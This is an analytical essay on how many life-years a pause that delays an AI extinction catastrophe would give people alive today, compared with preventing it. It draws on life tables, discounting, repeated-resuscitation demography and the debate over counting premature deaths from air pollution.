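# Delaying or preventing AI catastrophe: how to count the lives of people alive today

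## What it means to save a life that will end anyway

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than today's systems could kill everyone on Earth. Many proposed remedies, such as a pause in development, might delay this catastrophe without preventing it, and it is not obvious how much such a delay is worth to the people now alive. Suppose the catastrophe would come next year, but a treaty delays it by ten years, after which it kills everyone. Did the treaty save eight billion lives, none, or some number in between?

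The treaty could be said to save roughly eight billion lives, because that many people would have died next year and did not. It could also be said to save none, because the same catastrophe killed those who were left ten years later. If we count only deaths, the treaty can even look harmful. *guys i might be an e acc*, a post on the online forum LessWrong ("e/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development), judges a ten-year pause mainly by the deaths it would add. A commenter raised nearly the same case as the treaty, asking whether such a pause meant only 600 million extra deaths or also something like 80 billion extra years of life. The 600 million is ten years of ordinary deaths at the post's figure of 60 million a year. The 80 billion is eight billion people times ten years, which is slightly too high because some of those people would die of other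 causes before the ten years ran out.

Counting years of life describes the treaty's effect better than counting lives saved. The treaty gave each person up to ten more years, which is a substantial gain, though much less than a child would have had without the catastrophe.

### Counting only people alive now

Present-generation accounting values an action only by its effects on people alive at a stated date. If the date is today, a baby born in the fifth year of the treaty is not counted, and neither are the later generations who would have lived if the catastrophe had not happened. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which also considers every future generation that might exist. Lewis (2018) notes in *The person-affecting value of existential risk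 reduction* that some person-affecting views, like present-generation accounting, count only people who exist now, while others also count people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On the wider views, an extinction a hundred years from now would still harm those alive at the time.

Counting only the lives of people alive today is attractive mainly because it requires no opinion about the value of people who do not exist yet. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, argue that extinction would keep an enormous number of possible people from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise, and that it would have governments impose extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. Their cost-benefit argument assumes only that the present generation matters, and it still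 concludes that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes.

Counting only people alive today makes delay much more valuable relative to prevention. If future generations count too, prevention preserves humanity's whole future and a ten-year delay preserves only ten years of it, so the delay looks close to worthless by comparison. But people alive today each have at most about a century left to lose, so ten years is not a negligible fraction of what prevention would save them. This may not hold if advanced AI itself lengthens lives, a possibility on which Bostrom's model of when to launch it depends.

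### A death deferred

Everyone now alive will die, with or without a catastrophe. In *Against “Saving Lives”*, a philosopher's paper on rationing medical care, Chappell (2015) writes that "Death is never banished; merely postponed," unless research into immortality succeeds. Saving a life means extending it, and some extensions are longer than others. In Chappell's example, three patients need the same rare drug, and the hospital has enough to treat either Alice alone or both Brian and Cody. If treated, Alice could expect to live twenty more years, while Brian and Cody, who also have cancer, could expect five each. Counting lives favours treating Brian and Cody, but counting years favours Alice by twenty to ten, and Chappell would treat Alice.

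John Harris argued in 1987 that each life counts for one, so priority should go to saving as many lives as possible, not as many years. Chappell replies that Harris concedes that "life-saving" always means death-postponing, and that it therefore makes no sense to treat one extra year for one person as equal to twenty for another. Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein take a middle position, holding that if doctors save five people for two years each, it matters both that five people go on living and that they live ten more years in total. This dispute is easier to settle for an extinction than for a hospital, because a catastrophe that would kill everyone threatens the same eight billion people whether a measure delays it or prevents it, and only the years of life gained differ.

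Postponing a catastrophe moves it to a later date without changing its probability, while preventing it means it never happens. Suppose a catastrophe tomorrow would kill a woman who would otherwise live for fifty more years and a man who would otherwise live for eight. Postponing it by ten years gives her ten more years and him eight. Preventing it gives her fifty and him eight, so he gains the same either way. If the catastrophe had only a one-in-five chance of happening, the expected gains would be a fifth as large, and the woman would gain two years from postponement and ten from prevention.

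Saving a life means delaying a death, so a measure's value to people alive today depends on how long it would delay their deaths and how likely it is to do so.

### Measuring the years

*Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial, defines the survival probability S(t) as the probability that an individual survives from some starting point, such as a cancer diagnosis, to a later time t. For the world as a whole, the survival curve S(t) is the share of people alive today who would still be alive after t years if only ordinary causes, meaning everything except the catastrophe, killed them. It starts at 1 and comes close to 0 after a century.

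The area under this curve is remaining life expectancy, the average number of years that people have left. In a village of four people who will live for another 10, 20, 40 and 50 years, the curve stays at 1 for ten years, at 0.75 for the next ten, at 0.5 for the next twenty and at 0.25 for the last ten. The area is 10 + 7.5 + 10 + 2.5 = 30 years, which is also the average of the four lifespans remaining. A life-year is one person living for one year, so the village has 120 life-years left, and a catastrophe tomorrow would destroy all of them.

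Published figures for the whole world use a rougher method, subtracting people's average age from life expectancy at birth. Lewis subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds to 40 years. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the ages they use. This method also underestimates the years people have left, because early deaths lower life expectancy at birth, and anyone who has reached 60 has already survived the ages when those deaths occur.

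Counting life-years instead of lives can greatly change how two programmes compare. *Where Now for Saving Lives?* (Zeckhauser and Shepard, 1976) simulated two programmes for 10,000 men aged thirty. Emergency vehicles with equipment to restart a stopped heart saved 412 men, who gained 8.3 years on average, and a low-cholesterol diet saved 153, who gained 15.6. The vehicles therefore saved nearly three times as many lives as the diet, but only about 1.4 times as many life-years. Zeckhauser and Shepard admitted that the medical inputs were shaky, but the reason for the difference is sound enough. A man revived by an ambulance crew still has a bad heart, and in the simulation the vehicles raised the number of repeat attacks per victim from 0.58 to 0.68.

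Zeckhauser and Shepard also used the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which takes health into account. A year at full function scores 1 and a year dead scores 0. The score for an impairment comes from a hypothetical operation that either restores full function, without lengthening life, or kills the patient immediately. If a patient would be indifferent to having the operation when its chance of success is 90%, a year with that impairment scores 0.9. They gave the year of a heart attack 0.8 and each later year 0.95, so a man who lives for ten years from the start of that year has 0.8 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.35 QALYs. If a catastrophe leaves no survivors, these weights affect only the value of the years that people would otherwise have lived.

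A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. At 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a life-year ten years from now counts for about 0.74 of a present one, and a life-year fifty years from now for about 0.23. Discounting therefore narrows the gap between postponement and prevention, since the years that a short postponement adds are near and most of those that only prevention adds are far off. Bostrom warns against counting the risk of death twice. People may care less about later years because they might not live to see them, but if a calculation already includes the chance of dying, its discount rate should reflect only pure impatience.

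### From a yearly hazard to a probability

The calculation depends on two rates. Ordinary mortality, m, is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than the catastrophe. The catastrophe hazard, h, is the yearly chance that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Yearly hazards do not simply add up to a probability. Cut a year into n equal parts. The chance of getting through one part without a catastrophe is about 1 − h/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as the parts get shorter. Getting through several years means multiplying such terms, and when one multiplies them the exponents add. So let H be the sum of the hazards over a period. The chance of reaching the end without a catastrophe is e^(−H), and the chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is

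1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard of 1% a year, H is 0.1 after ten years and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5%. The probability is 39% after fifty years and 63% after a hundred, whereas adding the annual risks would give 100%. Addition overstates the risk because a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so the years after it carry no further risk. The formula also works when the hazard changes. Five years at 2% followed by twenty years at 0.5% give H = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, a probability of about 18%. The correction hardly matters for small risks, so Lewis could safely treat a 1% risk over a century as 0.01% a year. The correction is noticeable when Shulman and Thornley convert a 17% risk per century into about 1.85% per decade, rather than 1.7%.

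Ordinary mortality accumulates in the same way, but no single rate describes it well. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of eight billion people. His simplest model gives everyone a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, the rate needed for an average of forty remaining years. The two figures are consistent because the chance of dying is low for most people now and climbs steeply as they age. The difference matters for short delays, since 22% of today's population would die over ten years at a constant 2.5%, but only 7 to 8% would if the present rate held.

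A person is alive after t years only if no ordinary cause has killed them and the catastrophe has not happened. If the two risks are independent, the chance of this is S(t) × e^(−H), where S(t) is the chance of surviving ordinary causes and e^(−H) is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened. If 92% of today's people would survive ordinary causes for ten years and H is 0.1, the expected share still alive is about 83%.

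### Measures that may only delay, and measures that might prevent

Pauses, slowdowns and moratoria are the measures that critics suspect of only postponing catastrophe. If nothing else has changed when a pause ends, the same dangerous step follows later. The proposals differ widely in length. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. Others want an indefinite moratorium even if the chance of annihilation is as low as one in ten. Bostrom disagrees with both. Yudkowsky and Soares would set no end date to their treaty, though on Bostrom's reading they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A ban that outlasted everybody now alive would give those people exactly as many years as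 prevention would, even if the catastrophe came in the end.

The main hope for prevention is a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. If developers had a method that worked for systems of any capability, it would prevent catastrophe from AI with aims of its own, not just delay it.

Advocates of delay usually argue that it would make AI catastrophe less likely as well as later. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticizes this case, summarizes their reasoning that slower development leaves more time for safety research and regulatory safeguards. *guys i might be an e acc* also allows for a reduction in risk, with a guess that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% if AI capabilities stood still throughout. The commenter assumed that the pause would leave the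 chance unchanged, in which case it would only delay the risk by ten years. If the 5% guess is right, the pause would prevent half the risk and delay the rest.

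## How many life-years a postponed extinction gives people alive today

Take N people who are alive today and a catastrophe that is certain to kill everyone T years from now. Without the catastrophe, N × S(t) of these people would still be alive after t years, and each of them would be adding to the total of life-years lived. The catastrophe leaves the years before T untouched and removes every year after it, so it destroys

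N × ∫ S(t) dt, with t running from T onward.

Prevention gives all of this back. Postponement by D years gives back only the slice of the area that lies between the old date and the new one:

N × ∫ S(t) dt, with t running from T to T + D.

Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the share of prevention's value that a postponement provides. The number of people and the probability of the catastrophe cancel out.

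In the village of four people with 10, 20, 40 and 50 years left, a ten-year postponement gives each villager ten years, or 40 in all, a third of the 120 life-years that prevention would give. The next ten years of delay add only 30 life-years, because one villager has died by then, and the three decades after that add 20, 20 and 10. A fifty-year delay therefore gives all 120. In general, an extra year of delay adds one life-year for each person alive today who would still be living, so each year adds a little less than the one before.

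### Constant mortality

The calculation is easiest with the constant mortality of Bostrom's simplest model, m = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The survival curve is then S(t) = e^(−mt), and the area under it is 1/m, or 40 years. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen now, a delay of D years recovers (1 − e^(−mD))/m years per person, and dividing by 1/m gives the share of full credit:

1 − e^(−mD).

For eight billion people, prevention is worth 8 × 40 = 320 billion life-years, and postponement is worth the following.

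| Delay | Share of prevention's value | Life-years gained (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 7.9 |
| 2 years | 4.9% | 15.6 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 37.6 |
| 10 years | 22% | 71 |
| 20 years | 39% | 126 |
| 40 years | 63% | 202 |
| 100 years | 92% | 294 |

For a delay of a few years, each year of postponement gives people alive today about one fortieth of the life-years that prevention would. Later years add less, and it takes about 28 years of delay to reach half of prevention's value.

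The date of the catastrophe does not appear in the formula. If the catastrophe is due in twenty years instead of now, fewer of today's people will be alive when it happens, but this reduces the life-years gained from prevention and from postponement by the same factor, e^(−mT). This holds only because the model unrealistically assumes that people never age, so someone who has survived twenty years still has 40 years ahead on average.

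Discounting at a rate of ρ has the same effect as raising the death rate from m to m + ρ, so the share becomes 1 − e^(−(m+ρ)D). A ten-year delay is worth 22% as much as prevention when all years count equally, 33% at Bostrom's low discount rate of 1.5%, and 42% at his medium rate of 3%. The share rises because discounting mostly affects later years. At 3%, the value of prevention falls from 40 years per person to about 18, while the value of the ten-year delay falls only from 8.8 to 7.7. The rest of this section leaves discounting out.

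### Two hundred million deaths a year

A constant mortality of 2.5% would mean that 200 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Bostrom's own daily count works out to less than a third as many a year. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which republishes United Nations estimates, puts deaths in 2026 at 63.6 million. Even in 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, 69.7 million people died. Projected deaths are highest in 2100, at 122.9 million in a population of about ten billion.

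According to GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, which uses the United Nations life tables for 2026, the yearly chance of dying is 0.06% at age 12, 0.16% at 30, 1.03% at 60 and 5.86% at 80. It reaches 2.5% only at about 70. Assuming a constant 2.5% makes a ten-year-old's yearly risk more than thirty times too high and a ninety-year-old's a sixth of the real figure. These errors can offset each other enough to make the average number of years remaining about right, but the number of deaths in the next few years will still be wrong.

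A constant m can match either how long people have left to live or how many of them die each year, but not both. To match the actual death rate, m would have to be 0.77% a year, and the average person would then have 130 years left.

Under constant mortality, 1 − e^(−mD) is both the share of prevention's value that a delay recovers and the share of people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. For a ten-year delay, both are 22%. In reality, the two shares are far apart, and only the first is near 22%.

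### Real ages and real life tables

A better estimate needs the number of people at each age and their chance of surviving each later year. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* (Visic) gives the population in five-year age groups, again from United Nations data, with a total of 8.30 billion people in July 2026. GeoRank's life table gives the survival chances.

The calculation treats everyone in an age group as being at the group's middle age. For example, there are 605 million people aged 35 to 39. At 37 and a half, they have an average of 41.2 years left, so this group would lose about 25 billion life-years in an immediate extinction. If the extinction came ten years later, 97.2% of them would still be alive, with an average of 32.2 years left. Their expected loss would then be 0.972 × 32.2 = 31.3 years each, so the delay would give them an average of 41.2 − 31.3 = 9.9 years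 each.

The groups total 372 billion life-years, or about 45 years per person. This is more than Bostrom's 40 and much more than Lewis's 32.5. Lewis's mean age of 38 seems too old, since Visic's age groups imply a mean of about 34 even now, after eight more years of population ageing. The rest of the shortfall comes from subtracting mean age from life expectancy at birth, which gives just under 40 years even with a mean age of 34 and GeoRank's current life expectancy of 73.8 years.

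| Delay | Life-years gained (billions) | Share of prevention's value | People who die of ordinary causes during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.3 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 16.5 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 5 years | 41 | 11% | 4% |
| 10 years | 80 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 years | 152 | 41% | 18% |
| 40 years | 268 | 72% | 43% |
| 100 years | 372 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For short delays, using life tables instead of constant mortality hardly changes the share of prevention's value that a delay provides. A ten-year delay is worth 21% of prevention with the life tables and 22% with constant mortality, or 9.6 and 8.8 life-years per person. The results are close because nearly everyone survives a short delay under either assumption, so the gain per person is a little less than the length of the delay.

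Over ten years, constant mortality gives 1.8 billion deaths among eight billion people, whereas the life tables give about 680 million among 8.3 billion. As a rough check, StatisticsTimes's projected deaths for 2026 to 2035 add up to 685 million. That projection includes children born during the decade, which raises it, and allows for falling death rates, which lowers it. Either method works for estimating how many life-years a ten-year delay gives, but an analyst who also counts the deaths during the delay as a harm needs the life tables. Bostrom's results on when to launch superintelligence are vulnerable to overcounting these deaths, because in his model anyone who dies while waiting misses a much longer life.

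The shape of the survival curve matters more for long delays. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* points out that very few people die at exactly the age that life expectancy indicates. If everyone alive today had exactly 45 years left, a forty-year delay would be worth 89% of prevention. If people instead had the same risk of dying every year, with the same average time left, it would be worth 59%, because some would die almost at once and others would live for well over a century. The real figure, 72%, is about halfway between them. For a ten-year delay, the figures are 22% with exactly 45 years left, 20% with constant risk, and 21% in reality.

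The value of a short delay is much more certain than the value of prevention. A ten-year delay gives each person 8.6 years with Lewis's 32.5 years and constant mortality, and 9.6 years with the life tables, a difference of about a tenth. Prevention gives 32.5 years by the first method and 45 by the second, a difference of more than a third. Estimates of the share of prevention's value that a short delay secures therefore differ mostly because they assume different lifespans without a catastrophe.

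Even 45 years is probably too low, because GeoRank's table uses death rates from a single year, and these rates have been falling for decades. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) estimates global life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024 and projects about 77.4 by 2054. If such improvements raised the average remaining lifetime from 45 years to 48, a ten-year delay would be worth about 20% of prevention instead of 21%. Much larger gains in longevity would change the comparison considerably, but the recent trend would not produce them.

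When the calculation accounts for aging, the result depends on the date of the catastrophe. If extinction is due in twenty years, 6.8 billion of the people alive today will still be living by then, and they will be older. Prevention would save them 220 billion life-years. Delaying the catastrophe from year 20 to year 30 would save 63 billion, or 29% of that. If extinction were due now, a ten-year delay would save more life-years (80 billion), but only 21% of what prevention would save. A delay saves a larger share of the life-years at stake when the people it protects have fewer years left.

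### What a delay is worth at different ages

The average conceals large differences between people. For someone aged x, let l(x) be the proportion of newborns who survive to that age, and e(x) the average number of years that people of that age have left. After a delay of D years, the expected years still at risk are e(x + D) multiplied by the chance of surviving the delay, l(x + D)/l(x). The share that a delay secures is therefore

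1 − [l(x + D) × e(x + D)] / [l(x) × e(x)].

GeoRank's table gives the following results, in years gained and as a share of what prevention would give.

| Age now | Average years left | 5-year delay | 20-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.8 | 5.0 (7%) | 19.9 (30%) | 48.0 (72%) |
| 40 | 38.8 | 5.0 (13%) | 19.2 (50%) | 37.9 (98%) |
| 60 | 21.7 | 4.9 (22%) | 16.7 (77%) | 21.7 (100%) |
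| 80 | 8.5 | 4.2 (50%) | 8.4 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |

A five-year delay gives a 10-year-old five more years of life and an 80-year-old about four, because 31% of people who reach 80 die before 85. If extinction were prevented, the child could expect another 67 years and the 80-year-old eight and a half. A twenty-year delay gives the 80-year-old almost as many years as prevention would, but it gives the child less than a third as many. Even with a fifty-year delay, the child would die at 60.

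Prevention favors the young more than postponement does. People under 25 make up 40% of the world's population but would receive 57% of the life-years saved by prevention, while people aged 60 and over make up 15% and would receive only 5%. A ten-year delay would spread its benefits much more evenly, with 41% of the life-years going to people under 25 and 13% to those aged 60 and over. If a year counts equally at every age, young people bear most of the loss when extinction is delayed rather than prevented. Whether it should count equally is a separate moral question.

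How many years people have left also depends on where they live, though less than on their age. In the longest-lived of the 197 countries that GeoRank ranks, a thirty-year-old can expect to live 57 more years, to 87. In the shortest-lived, a thirty-year-old can expect 35 more, to 65. Ten years is therefore about 17% of the remaining lifetime in the first country and 28% in the second. These figures assume that each country's current death rates continue, which is more doubtful where life expectancy is low and has room to rise.

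### When a delay becomes as good as prevention

The longer extinction is delayed, the fewer years of life people alive today would lose to it. Under the life tables, a delay of about 25 years gives them half the life-years that prevention would, a delay of 50 years gives 83%, 75 years gives 98%, and 80 years gives 99%. In GeoRank's table, 1.4% of newborns reach 100, and those who do live another 2.3 years on average. A baby born today would therefore lose about twelve days of expected life if extinction came in a hundred years. Nearly everyone else alive today would lose even less, and the total loss across the population would be well under a hundredth of one per cent of the loss from extinction now.

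For people alive today, a delay of more than about a century is therefore worth the same as prevention. On this accounting, they would have no reason to give up anything extra for a permanent solution. They would also have no reason to avert a catastrophe at least a century away, even if doing so took little effort, because nearly everyone it killed would have been born after today.

Assuming constant mortality obscures this result because it produces far more centenarians than any real population has. Under that assumption, 8% of today's population, more than 600 million people, would still be alive after 100 years, with another 40 years ahead of them on average. Prevention therefore still looks noticeably better than a century's delay, and the difference falls to 1% only when the delay reaches 184 years.

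The share of prevention's benefit that a delay provides depends on both the length of the delay and the new date of the catastrophe. If extinction is due in 40 years, 43% of today's people will already have died of other causes, and prevention would give the rest about 104 billion life-years. Delaying extinction by another 40 years would save 97% of these, because hardly anyone alive today will be alive in 80 years. If extinction were due now, a 40-year delay would save only 72% of the life-years that prevention would.

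For people alive today, a hundred-year delay is close to prevention because of current human lifespans. The modest gains in lifespan that the United Nations projects would raise the hundred-year figure by only a few years. If some technology let people alive today live for several centuries, such a delay would no longer be close to prevention, and the survival curve in the formula would have to extend much further.

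## Why a count of deaths averted misleads

Suppose again that extinction would happen now, but a treaty delays it by ten years. The average person alive today then gains 9.6 years of life. Governments and newspapers usually describe a danger by the number of people it kills, so one might ask how many deaths the treaty averts. The answer depends on whose deaths we count and which causes we include.

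One could count how many people alive today the catastrophe would kill. Extinction now would kill all 8.30 billion. Extinction in ten years would kill 7.62 billion, because about 680 million would already have died of ordinary causes. By this count, the treaty averts 680 million deaths, but those people would still die within the ten years, of causes such as heart disease or cancer. People who live through the whole delay gain more from it than those 680 million do, yet they add nothing to the count. A pandemic that doubled ordinary deaths during the decade would make the treaty look better, by doubling the number of deaths it seems to avert.

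One could instead count everyone the catastrophe kills, including people born during the delay. With about 130 million births a year, the world would have roughly 8.9 billion people in ten years, after subtracting ordinary deaths. On this count, the treaty adds some 600 million deaths. Whether a birth during the delay is a benefit is a separate moral question, but hardly anyone would consider those births a reason not to delay the extinction.

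One could also count deaths from any cause among people alive today. That total is 8.30 billion whether extinction comes now, in ten years or never, so by this count neither the treaty nor a permanent solution averts any deaths.

| What one counts (billions) | Extinction now | Extinction in ten years | No extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today whom the catastrophe kills | 8.30 | 7.62 | 0 |
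| Everyone whom the catastrophe kills | 8.30 | about 8.9 | 0 |
| People alive today who die of any cause | 8.30 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| Life-years that people alive today lose to the catastrophe | 372 | 292 | 0 |

The ten-year delay is worth 8% as much as prevention if we count the people alive today whom the catastrophe kills, but 21% as much if we count life-years.

### Saving the same people ten times

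Now suppose that governments delay the extinction a year at a time, by signing a one-year treaty and renewing it annually. Each year, they could truthfully say that everyone on Earth would have died without the treaty. Counting only people alive at the start, the first treaty saves 8.3 billion lives, the second slightly fewer and the tenth about 7.7 billion. By this count, the ten treaties together save about 80 billion lives, although only 8.3 billion people were ever at risk. A single ten-year treaty with the same effect would count as saving 8.3 billion.

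Counting life-years avoids this problem. The first one-year delay adds 8.3 billion life-years, the second adds 8.2 billion, and all ten together add 80 billion, the same as the single ten-year treaty. The totals match because, in the postponement formula, each delay adds a separate slice of the area under the survival curve.

The ten treaties saved about 80 billion lives and added about 80 billion life-years. The totals match because each "life saved" was extended by about one year. The first total is therefore a count of one-year extensions, and calling them lives saved is misleading.

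Counting each person only once would bring the total back down to 8.3 billion. But then a one-year delay would count as saving as many lives as a hundred-year delay, because both save everyone once.

### Repeated resuscitation

Demographers have met the same problem with ordinary deaths. When death rates fall, many people live past the age at which they would have died under the old rates, and some of them escape death several times. In *Repeated Resuscitation* (*Demography*, 1987), Vaupel and Yashin calculated how often this happens.

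Vaupel and Yashin's model starts from the death rate at each age and supposes that progress lowers it. They treat the difference between the old and new rates as a rate of rescue. In the model, people still die at the old rate, but some are brought back to life, and this can happen to the same person any number of times. They assume that a revived person has the same prospects as anyone else of that age.

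Let l(x) be the share of newborns who reach age x under the old death rates, and l′(x) the share who reach it under the new ones. Adding up the rate of rescue from birth to age x gives

Λ(x) = ln[l′(x) / l(x)].

The share of newborns who are alive at age x after exactly i rescues is then

l(x) × Λ(x)^i / i!.

Among people who reach age x, the number of rescues per person therefore follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events, with mean Λ(x).

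In the working paper that preceded the article, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) applied this to women in the United States. Of 100,000 newborn girls, 1,719 would reach the age of 90 at the death rates of 1900, and 18,933 would at the rates of 1980, an increase of 17,214. Of these additional women, 4,124 owed their lives to one rescue, 4,947 to two, and 1,813 to five or more. All 18,933 women had been rescued an average of about 2.4 times each, which is the natural logarithm of 18,933/1,719. Counting every rescue as a life saved would therefore give about 45,000 lives saved among fewer than 19,000 living women.

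The number of years a rescue adds also depends on death rates and on how many times the person has already been rescued. At the death rates of 1900, averting every woman's first death would have added 23.6 years to female life expectancy, raising it from 49 to nearly 73. Averting the second death as well would have added about ten more. At 1980 rates, the first rescue adds only 12 years and the second adds five and a half. For male life expectancy to reach 100 at 1980 rates, each man would need five rescues.

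Each rescue adds less life than the one before because people who have already been rescued several times are mostly old and have high death rates. If death rates did not rise with age, every rescue would add as much as the first.

Rescues also lead to more deaths later. If progress had halved American men's death rates at every age from their 1980 level, fewer men in each generation would die at each age up to 82, and more would die at each age after that. A real fall in deaths this year can therefore be temporary.

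The yearly treaties are an extreme case of repeated rescue. Someone revived by a doctor returns to ordinary prospects, but someone saved by a one-year treaty faces extinction again a year later, so the rescue is worth about a year to a child and a pensioner alike. Adding or comparing lives saved by a pause and lives saved by a vaccine therefore makes sense only after converting both into years of life.

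### The dispute over premature deaths

Air pollution researchers have debated a related problem. They often report how many premature deaths pollution causes, but their data may not be enough to determine that number.

Suppose two small towns are alike except that one has clean air and the other is smoky. In the clean town, four people die at 70, 75, 80 and 85. In the smoky town, four people die at 65, 70, 75 and 80. The smoke may have shortened each of their lives by five years, which would make four premature deaths. Or it may have killed one person at 65 who would have lived to 85 and not affected the other three, which would make one. The ages at death are the same in both cases, so data on ages at death can't show which is true. But the smoke took twenty life-years from the town either way.

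Hammitt, Morfeld, Tuomisto and colleagues (2020) argue in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* that mortality data cannot show whether everyone who breathes polluted air dies a little early or a few people die much earlier and the rest are unaffected. They argue that this uncertainty mostly does not affect the economic value of cleaner air, although more information about how the risk differs between individuals could change that value.

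In 2015 the *International Journal of Public Health* published an assessment of research for the World Health Organization's European office, by Marie-Eve Héroux and colleagues. It included a projection of 340,000 premature deaths from air pollution in 2020. Morfeld and Erren (2016), in *Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants*, objected in the same journal that the formula behind such numbers does not estimate premature deaths.

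The formula uses the relative risk, RR, which is the death rate of people exposed to more pollution divided by that of people exposed to less. Héroux and colleagues used an RR of 1.064 for people aged 30 and over, meaning that each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the death rate by 6.4%. The usual method takes (RR − 1)/RR, here 6.0%, as the share of deaths that pollution brought forward. But 6.0% is only how much the death rate would fall without the extra pollution. Pollution may have brought forward all the deaths in the smoky town or only one, whatever the death rates were.

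Héroux and her colleagues replied that the distinction disappears when one counts deaths from all causes. Since everyone dies in the end, pollution cannot add deaths but only bring them forward, so the formula must be estimating the deaths that came early. In a second letter, Morfeld and Erren agreed that pollution adds no deaths in the long run but denied that this rescues the formula. They relied on a proof from 1989 by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. If pollution raises death rates in the same proportion throughout, the true share of early deaths can lie anywhere between

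(RR − 1) / RR^(RR/(RR − 1))

and 100%. For an RR of 1.064, the lower limit is 2.3%. (The letter prints 2.8%, apparently by mistake, since only 2.3% fits its other figures.) The estimate of 6.0% could therefore be 164% too high or 94% too low, before one allows for any error in the RR itself.

In *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) partly conceded the point. They called the count "reasonable albeit ambiguous" and said they had never meant it to refer to individually identifiable deaths. They also said they had quoted the 340,000 figure from a European Commission report as an example.

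The two sides never agreed about the formula, but both preferred to count years of life lost. Two signatories of the 2017 reply had argued for this ten years earlier. In *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved*, Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley rejected the idea that removing a pollutant permanently lowers annual deaths by the number attributed to the pollutant. They wrote that removing it postpones deaths, so researchers would do better to estimate the effect on life expectancy.

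Morfeld and Erren warn that a total of life-years lost also becomes unreliable when researchers divide it by age or by cause of death. In the two towns, for example, the twenty lost years may belong to one person who died at 65 or to four people who died at different ages.

This uncertainty doesn't arise with extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time. The number of premature deaths is known exactly, and so is the distribution of lost years by age, apart from the uncertainty in life tables. But the number of premature deaths is still a poor guide to the harm. Delaying extinction by forty years would give today's ten-year-olds more than half of the years they would lose if it happened now, yet nearly all of them would still die prematurely.

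### What to count instead

The smallest fix is to count only the deaths averted within a stated period. Five years into the ten-year treaty, about 4% of today's people would have died of ordinary causes. Without the treaty all of them would be dead, so the treaty would have averted nearly 8 billion deaths. On the treaty's last day the figure would be 7.6 billion, and a day later, after the catastrophe, it would be zero. Prevention would avert about 7.6 billion deaths within ten years but almost none within a hundred, because nearly all of today's people would have died by then anyway. The choice of closing date can therefore make a delay look as good as prevention or make prevention look worthless.

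Period counts work better for ordinary causes of death, provided that the calculation allows for the later deaths of the people saved. *A Web-Based Tool for Quantification of Potential Gains in Life Expectancy* does this by removing some of the survivors in later years, at the same death rates as other people of their age. The survivors who remain are the extra people alive at each date. Adding up their numbers over all dates, rather than choosing one date, gives the life-years gained. For the ten-year treaty, that is an average of about 8 billion extra people for ten years, or about 80 billion life-years.

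Life-years can be converted into a number of lives, called life equivalents, by dividing them by the average number of years a person has left. A ten-year delay gains eighty billion life-years, which at 45 years each come to about 1.8 billion life equivalents, compared with 8.3 billion for prevention. Life equivalents add up correctly, as life-years do, so ten one-year delays give the same total as one ten-year delay. But readers may imagine that 1.8 billion people live out their lives and 6.5 billion gain nothing, when nearly everyone gains about ten years and then dies.

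The result also depends heavily on how many life-years are counted as one life. *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* estimates that avoidable deaths of Māori children result in the loss of 5,210 life-years a year, and converts these into 66.8 "statistical lives". That is 78 years each, close to a whole lifetime, as one would expect for deaths in childhood. Discounting at 8% a year shrinks the 66.8 lives to 10.6. Dividing the treaty's 80 billion life-years by 78 gives 1.0 billion lives, while dividing by Lewis's 32.5 gives 2.5 billion.

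A count of life equivalents can also mislead. Hamilton's *20 million years of life lost to COVID-19* (2021) reports an analysis of 81 countries that found more than 20 million life-years lost in 2020, an average of 16 per death, which implies about 1.25 million deaths. At 45 life-years per life equivalent, the same loss is about 440,000 life equivalents, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell how many people had died.

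Life-years need no such divisor, but a total may not show how they are distributed. Eighty billion life-years could mean ten years for each of eight billion people or forty years for each of two billion, and some people would not think these equally good. Some life-year measures also leave people out. County Health Rankings' *Premature Death* counts only the years lost before the age of 75. A death at 35 therefore counts eight times as much as a death at 70, and a death at 80 does not count. By this measure, an 80-year-old would gain nothing from the ten-year treaty, and a 70-year-old would gain at most five years.

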